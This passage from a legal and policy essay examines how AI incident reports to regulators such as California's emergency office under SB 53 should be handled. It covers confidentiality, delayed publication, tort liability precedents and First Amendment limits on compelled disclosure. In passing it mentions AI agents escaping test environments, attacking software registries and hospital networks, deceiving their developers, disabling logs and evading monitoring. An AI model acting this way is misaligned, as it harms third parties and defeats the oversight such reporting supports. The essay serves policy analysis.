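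SB 53's short form makes that check difficult because it has no questions about whether the agent is still active, whether the developer has warned the victims, or whether other companies' models might have the same weakness. With those three answers, even a nonspecialist could decide which reports to send to an expert that day. Developers file the form through a portal on the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, under the state's cybersecurity center. Staff there should be well placed to recognize an intrusion, but perhaps less well placed to recognize a model that deceives its own developer.

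The EU's AI Office is better equipped, with more than 125 staff in 2025, although that number includes people working on research funding and industrial policy. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models itself, ask developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine those that refuse. The office also seems to read what it receives, because it judged the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate and asked for more.

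California may soon give its officials stronger powers. Recommendations published in November 2026 would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators had already promised a "comprehensive" package of bills at an October hearing. The power to shut down a model would make early reports much more valuable, but it would also make misreading them more harmful, so the state would need far more than two people to use that power responsibly.

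### Who controls the agency

Congress designed the CPSC to resist political pressure. It has up to five commissioners, and the Act allows the president to remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members without citing either ground. One was Hoehn-Saric, who had chaired the Commission during the Peloton settlement. A federal judge reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued. One of the two remaining members left in August. That left Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, as the only commissioner, and the Act requires at least two for a quorum.

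The agency kept working, settling with Clorox, Shimano and Johnson Health Tech Trading in 2026, and Feldman was still acting chairman that August. But a company that has agreed to settle has little reason to question whether the Commission had enough members to act, while a company fighting a recall order or trying to stop a public warning under Section 6(b) has a strong reason to do so. Losing a quorum may therefore hinder the agency most when it has to act against a company's wishes.

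An agency under the White House's control could also treat AI companies unevenly. The administration has negotiated its safety accord directly with six of them, and the official designing the federal reporting channel works for the Department of War. An official the president can dismiss at any time may hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses a favored company, or be quick to publish one about a company out of favor. Either habit would make developers less candid.

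California's emergency office answers to the governor, Gavin Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027. Under SB 53, the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, can also forward incident reports. Illinois goes further and requires developers to report to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. Sending reports to two offices that don't answer to the same person seems an easy safeguard, since only one of them has to act.

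Anthropic has suggested relying on judges instead. According to Leathley, the company wrote to Newsom in October that courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks. Judges are harder to pressure than agency heads, but someone would still have to bring them the evidence, which would often be in a confidential report.

A further difficulty is that few people know both AI and regulation. Michael Chen, a member of the Carnegie writing group, now works at California's emergency office, which should help the office understand the reports it receives. Another member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI. An agency that recruits from this group will have staff who understand the reports, but some of those staff will have friends at the companies that submit them, or will later work there themselves.

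### Confidential now, public later

As one compromise, developers could report immediately in confidence, then publish an account by a fixed date. The agency would get candid information early, and the public could eventually check what the agency did with it.

SB 53 offers much less than this. Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the emergency office must send the governor and legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymize and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

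The first report may contain very little. The office decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold, so the best-known AI incident of 2026 could be missing from it. Anonymity is also hard to preserve because there are so few developers that readers will guess whose model was involved if the office describes an incident in any detail. Without detail, they will learn almost nothing. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record, and an annual count would not provide one.

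The office also has a poor record of publishing on time. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, 23 of the office's reviews of past disasters were unfinished, some from as far back as 2017. A legislator told LAist that the office's report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 began. The office replied that the reviews' complexity affects how long they take. A table of AI incidents should be quicker to produce, though EPA failed at an even simpler task.

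The public-records exemption matters most if the office falls behind. EPA resumed posting notices in the same month that PEER sued for them, but nobody could bring a similar lawsuit for SB 53 reports. Outsiders noticed EPA's lapse partly because the agency had previously posted hundreds of notices a year, whereas California has no earlier record to compare with.

Several existing or proposed arrangements combine private notice with later publication, though few of them set a firm date.

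| Arrangement | Who learns first | When the public learns | Experience so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 15(b) reports | CPSC | No fixed date | About six weeks until the agency's warning in the Peloton case |
| Section 8(e) notices | EPA | Within a week of a complete notice, as a goal | A three-year lapse before EPA set the goal |
| Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws | The software's maker | After 90 days if the maker has not fixed the flaw | Makers fix most flaws in time |
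| SAFE, the industry plan led by Nvidia | SAFE, within 4 working days | Within 30 days, where appropriate | A draft |
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized totals each year | First report due in 2027 |

Project Zero comes closest to the compromise. Its deadline works because Google's researchers can publish without anyone's permission, so a software maker gains nothing by stalling. The comparison is imperfect because an outside team, not the maker, finds and reports the flaws. Software makers can also usually fix a flaw within 90 days, while an AI developer may need much longer to change how a model behaves.

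The main objection to a fixed publication date is that developers will report less if they know the public will read their reports. EPA's lapse in posting companies' notices offers a rough test. If publicity discouraged companies from sending notices, the number should have risen once EPA stopped posting them. EPA posted an average of 525 notices a year in 2017 and 2018, then received about 440 a year while almost none appeared online. Some companies may not have known that posting had stopped, the pandemic may have reduced testing, and the later average is based on a minimum count of 1,240 notices. Still, the comparison shows no sign that companies reported more when their notices were kept from the public.

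Thirty days seems a reasonable starting point for AI. OpenAI's agents targeted the RubyGems registry in May 2026, and the public heard about it from independent researchers in September. If OpenAI had detected the episode in May and reported it promptly, a 30-day rule would have made it public by early July. The rule would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the public one day after it linked the attack to its agents.

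The law should require the developer, not the agency, to publish the account when the date arrives. A retirement or hiring freeze at the agency would then not delay publication. The agency could postpone publication if the account would help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw, but only for a limited period and with a public notice. The agency should also publish a running count of the reports it has received, without details, from the first day. Journalists and legislators could then see how many accounts were overdue.

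## How courts treat agency reports and compelled warnings

An AI law that required an immediate confidential report and a public account 30 days later would soon reach the courts. People harmed by an AI agent would argue that reporting to a regulator was not enough, and would seek the report as evidence. Some developers would argue that the government cannot compel these disclosures at all. Judges have already heard similar arguments in cases about drugs, medical devices, social media and climate reports.

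### Telling the agency does not replace a warning

In 2000, a clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine with Phenergan, a nausea drug made by Wyeth. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. She sued Wyeth for failure to warn. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her damages award.

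In 1967, Wyeth had told the FDA about an earlier amputation and worked with the agency to change the label. At least 20 patients had lost limbs this way before Levine did. The Court held that a manufacturer stays responsible for its own warnings, and that Wyeth could have strengthened this one without waiting for the FDA's permission. It noted that the FDA has limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs, while each manufacturer knows more about its own. An agency regulating AI would be at a similar disadvantage.

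Congress wrote a similar rule into Section 25 of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Complying with the CPSC's rules does not relieve a company of liability under state law, and the agency's failure to act is not admissible in a state-law suit over the product. A heater manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by telling the jury that it reported the jamming fan and the CPSC did nothing.

Congress can override state tort law. It barred states from adding to the FDA's requirements for medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this bar blocks most lawsuits over devices that have passed the agency's strictest review. AI developers have no such protection under federal law, so a developer that reports an escaped agent to California's emergency office probably still owes the victims any warning that tort law requires.

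### Suing over a missing report

Courts disagree about whether an injured patient can sue a device maker for failing to report earlier injuries to the FDA. If a maker had reported the dozens of injuries it knew about, for example, a surgeon might have seen the reports in the FDA's database and chosen a different implant.

The main obstacle to lawsuits over false reports to an agency is *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients with bone screws in their spines sued a consultant who had allegedly lied to the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because policing fraud on the FDA is the federal government's job. The Court also worried that companies afraid of juries would send the agency large amounts of information it did not want. People often raise the same concern about AI reports.

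*Riegel* and *Buckman* together leave patients only a narrow set of claims. A claim must match a federal requirement but rest on a state-law duty that would exist without that requirement. According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event Reporting Process*, plaintiffs are unlikely to succeed in most places.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2013), 11 judges ruled that federal law does not preempt a state-law claim that a manufacturer failed to report dangers to the FDA. Richard Stengel alleged that a Medtronic pain pump had left him paralyzed, and that the company had not told the FDA about known dangers. The judges distinguished *Buckman* because the patients in that case had relied on no state-law duty and complained only of fraud during the approval process. Yeary (2013), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, objected that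 the judges had confused failing to warn with failing to report. The Fifth Circuit had already allowed a similar claim in *Hughes v. Boston Scientific*, according to Public Citizen's *Ninth Circuit Holds “Parallel” Failure to Warn Claim Not Preempted*.

The Eighth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2010, in a case about Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads. These wires, which connect a defibrillator to the heart, sometimes broke. The court treated the claims about missing reports as an attempt by private parties to enforce federal law, which *Buckman* forbids.

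*Stengel* was also a federal court's reading of Arizona law, and the Arizona Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2018 in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, a case about another pain pump. The court held that only federal law required Medtronic to report to the FDA (Justia, *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc*, 2018). The Products Liability Law Reporter notes a further reason, that the FDA has no obligation to pass reports on to patients. Pigott and Tabura (2019), in *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc*, conclude that the decision "effectively invalidated" *Stengel*. That is true for Arizona, but a California appeals court had allowed a similar claim in 2014, and most frontier developers are based in California.

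The reasoning in *Conklin* makes some sense. If reporting to the agency does not satisfy the duty to warn, as Osborn Maledon's *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc* explains the ruling, then failing to report does not breach that duty either. *Stengel* better reflects how information reaches doctors, since the FDA publishes many of the reports it receives. But one *Stengel* judge wrote separately that the patient would have to prove that the reports would have reached his doctors in time to prevent the injury.

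A victim of an AI agent would find that very hard to prove under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a hospital could rarely show that a report about an earlier escape would have reached it. *Buckman* should not be an obstacle, because it protects federal agencies and SB 53 reports go to a state agency. If Congress creates a federal duty to report AI incidents, it should say whether victims can sue over missing reports, or courts may again spend years disagreeing about it.

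The Consumer Product Safety Act lets injured people sue over knowing violations of the CPSC's rules, and some consumers argued that this covered breaches of the Section 15(b) reporting rules. Federal appeals courts have rejected this argument since *Drake v. Honeywell* (1986), so a buyer hurt by a defective heater can sue over the defect but not over the late report. Penalties for late reporting therefore depend entirely on the government noticing the violation, as they would under SB 53.

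### Using a report against the company that filed it

The consumer, drug and device rules all let a company report a problem without conceding fault. Under these no-admission clauses, a plaintiff cannot treat the report as an admission that the product was defective or caused the injury, but can often still obtain it and show it to the jury as evidence of what the company knew.

A developer might report on June 1 that one of its agents reached the internet without permission. In July, an agent running the same model might damage a hospital's network. At trial, the clause would help the developer argue that the June report conceded no defect. The hospital could still use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger weeks earlier, which is a large part of a negligence case.

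Developers have good reason to expect such cases. On November 12, 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California was about to sue OpenAI as well. Prosecutors could also use a company's report against it, because only individuals can invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

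The report might prompt a lawsuit over an incident that nobody outside the developer has noticed. It matters less when the victim already knows what happened, because a court can order the developer to produce its logs and internal messages.

Congress has given stronger protection to some reports. Private plaintiffs generally cannot use a hospital's report about a faulty device as evidence unless the hospital knew the report was false. No one can use a railroad's accident report to the government in a suit for damages over that accident. An AI law could copy these rules. SB 53's exemption from the public-records law is weaker, because it restricts what the state releases and probably would not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy of a report.

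### How courts test compelled speech

When the government makes a company disclose something, it regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
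- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer review* applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most survive.

The last test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about an Ohio rule that lawyers must disclose certain fee terms in their advertisements. The Court narrowed the test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers. Some of the notices mentioned abortion, which the Court held was not an "uncontroversial" topic. The Court also wrote that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

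Lower courts have since found that scientific disagreement, as well as political disagreement, can make a warning controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the city of Berkeley require a notice about cell phone radiation. But in 2023, in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. The judges noted that California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making companies deliver it. A label telling users that an AI model might cause a catastrophe would also be controversial, because experts disagree about how likely that is.

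### Reports made to the state

Requiring companies to report to an official rather than to the public does not necessarily avoid these First Amendment tests. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. California pointed out that the assessments stayed confidential, but the judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the speech.

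The judges applied strict scrutiny, because a company cannot estimate the risk of harmful content without giving its opinion about which content is harmful. The law also made companies reduce that risk, which in the judges' view turned them into censors. California could have tried less restrictive measures, such as encouraging voluntary content filters. The requirement remained blocked when the Ninth Circuit heard a later appeal.

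A few weeks later, the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The law at issue required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. The state called this a transparency measure, but the court concluded that it required companies to reveal their views on politically fraught subjects. The court blocked these parts of the law, again under strict scrutiny.

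Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, expects the *NetChoice* ruling to help invalidate laws requiring risk assessments for AI. I think this reads too much into the ruling. The judges wrote that making businesses report certain types of risk from their services to the government "might not create a problem", and that the problem in this case was the focus on disfavored speech. A report that an AI agent broke out of its test environment does not involve opinions about what children should read.

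### Facts and forecasts

The most useful decision for AI is the Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 ruling in a challenge to two California climate laws. The court let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked a requirement to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, and a separate law requiring companies to report how climate change might affect their finances.

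The court treated disclosures of the companies' own emissions as commercial speech because they were factual and useful to investors. The judges wrote that the disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The financial risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw these predictions as value-laden judgments on a contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribed.

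These are the main Ninth Circuit results so far.

| What companies had to disclose | To whom | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation guidelines for cell phones | Customers | Allowed, 2019 |
| A cancer warning for glyphosate | Customers | Rejected, 2023 |
| The risk that children see harmful content | Attorney general, in confidence | Blocked, 2024 |
| How a platform defines hate speech and misinformation | Attorney general, in a public report | Blocked, 2024 |
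| Emissions from a company's own operations | The public | Allowed for now, 2026 |
| How climate change might affect a company's finances | The public | Blocked, 2026 |

Courts have blocked a confidential report and allowed several public disclosures, so who receives a disclosure explains little about how they rule. It matters more whether a company has to state facts about its own product or operations, or give an opinion on a disputed issue.

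By that measure, most of SB 53's incident form looks fairly safe. The date, a plain description of the incident and whether it involved internal use are all factual. The developer must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which can require judging whether the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are more open to challenge, because they are partly forecasts. California could reply that the developer is summarizing assessments of its own technology, and that whether a model can evade its monitoring is a technical question rather than a political one.

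This creates a difficulty for hazard reporting, because a duty that begins before anyone is hurt requires companies to say something about the future. A legislature could reduce the risk by tying the duty to observable facts, such as an agent disabling its log or passing a set score on a hacking test. The agency would then decide how dangerous those facts are. EPA's numerical guide to acute poisons works similarly.

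Courts also consider evidence that mandatory reporting works. In the climate case, the judges credited studies showing that companies cut their own emissions by about 7% to 8% when they have to report them. California had no comparable evidence for supply-chain reports, and that counted against it. A state defending an AI law would have no such direct measurements and might have to rely on research into data breaches.

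All of these climate rulings are preliminary, and the case could still go to a larger panel of judges or the Supreme Court. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of the emissions law can remain in force without the supply-chain provision. If it cannot, the valid requirements will be struck down too. A legislature writing an AI disclosure law could guard against that by making incident reports and risk forecasts separate duties, so that either can remain in force without the other.

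### Challenges to AI disclosure laws

The first direct test concerns California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law.

Sokhansanj and Arnold report that Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" as the case develops. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in support of transparency laws, which argues that large developers hold a monopoly on information about their systems. On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the judges had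 not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports on a second case, in which the trade group NetChoice is challenging a California law that will make social media platforms display mental health warnings written by the state. NetChoice argues that the law turns platforms into a mouthpiece for the government. Calvert (2026) agrees in *The Right Not to Speak* and calls the warnings subjective. If NetChoice wins, compulsory warning labels on chatbots will be harder to defend.

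Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53's incident reporting requirement on free-speech grounds. Developers may see little point in suing, since the law has required so few reports.

### Whether a confidential report is safer

A requirement to notify an agency is probably more likely to survive in court than a compelled public warning. A confidential report does not make a company criticize its own product in front of customers, and Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that do. The government can also explain why it needs the information. For example, if an AI agent is out of control in a hospital's network, only the developer has the logs, and a voluntary filter or public education campaign would not provide that information.

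Keeping reports confidential could also hurt the government's case. Courts have upheld disclosure requirements as regulations of commercial speech because the disclosures help people decide what to buy or where to invest. A confidential report to an emergency office doesn't help anyone make those decisions, and if it concerns an unreleased model, there may be no product to buy. A court could conclude that the report is not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny.

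An Oregon case offers some reassurance. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that drug-price information was commercial speech, even though manufacturers reported it to the state. But those drugs were already on the market, and PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade group, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. It also seems unlikely that the First Amendment forbids the kind of safety report that drug and device makers have filed with the FDA for decades.

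A requirement to warn the victim privately may be about as safe from legal challenge as a requirement to report to an agency. A message telling a server's owner that an AI agent entered the server on a certain date, using a certain password, contains only facts. Nobody else can supply those facts, so the requirement is easy to justify as narrow.
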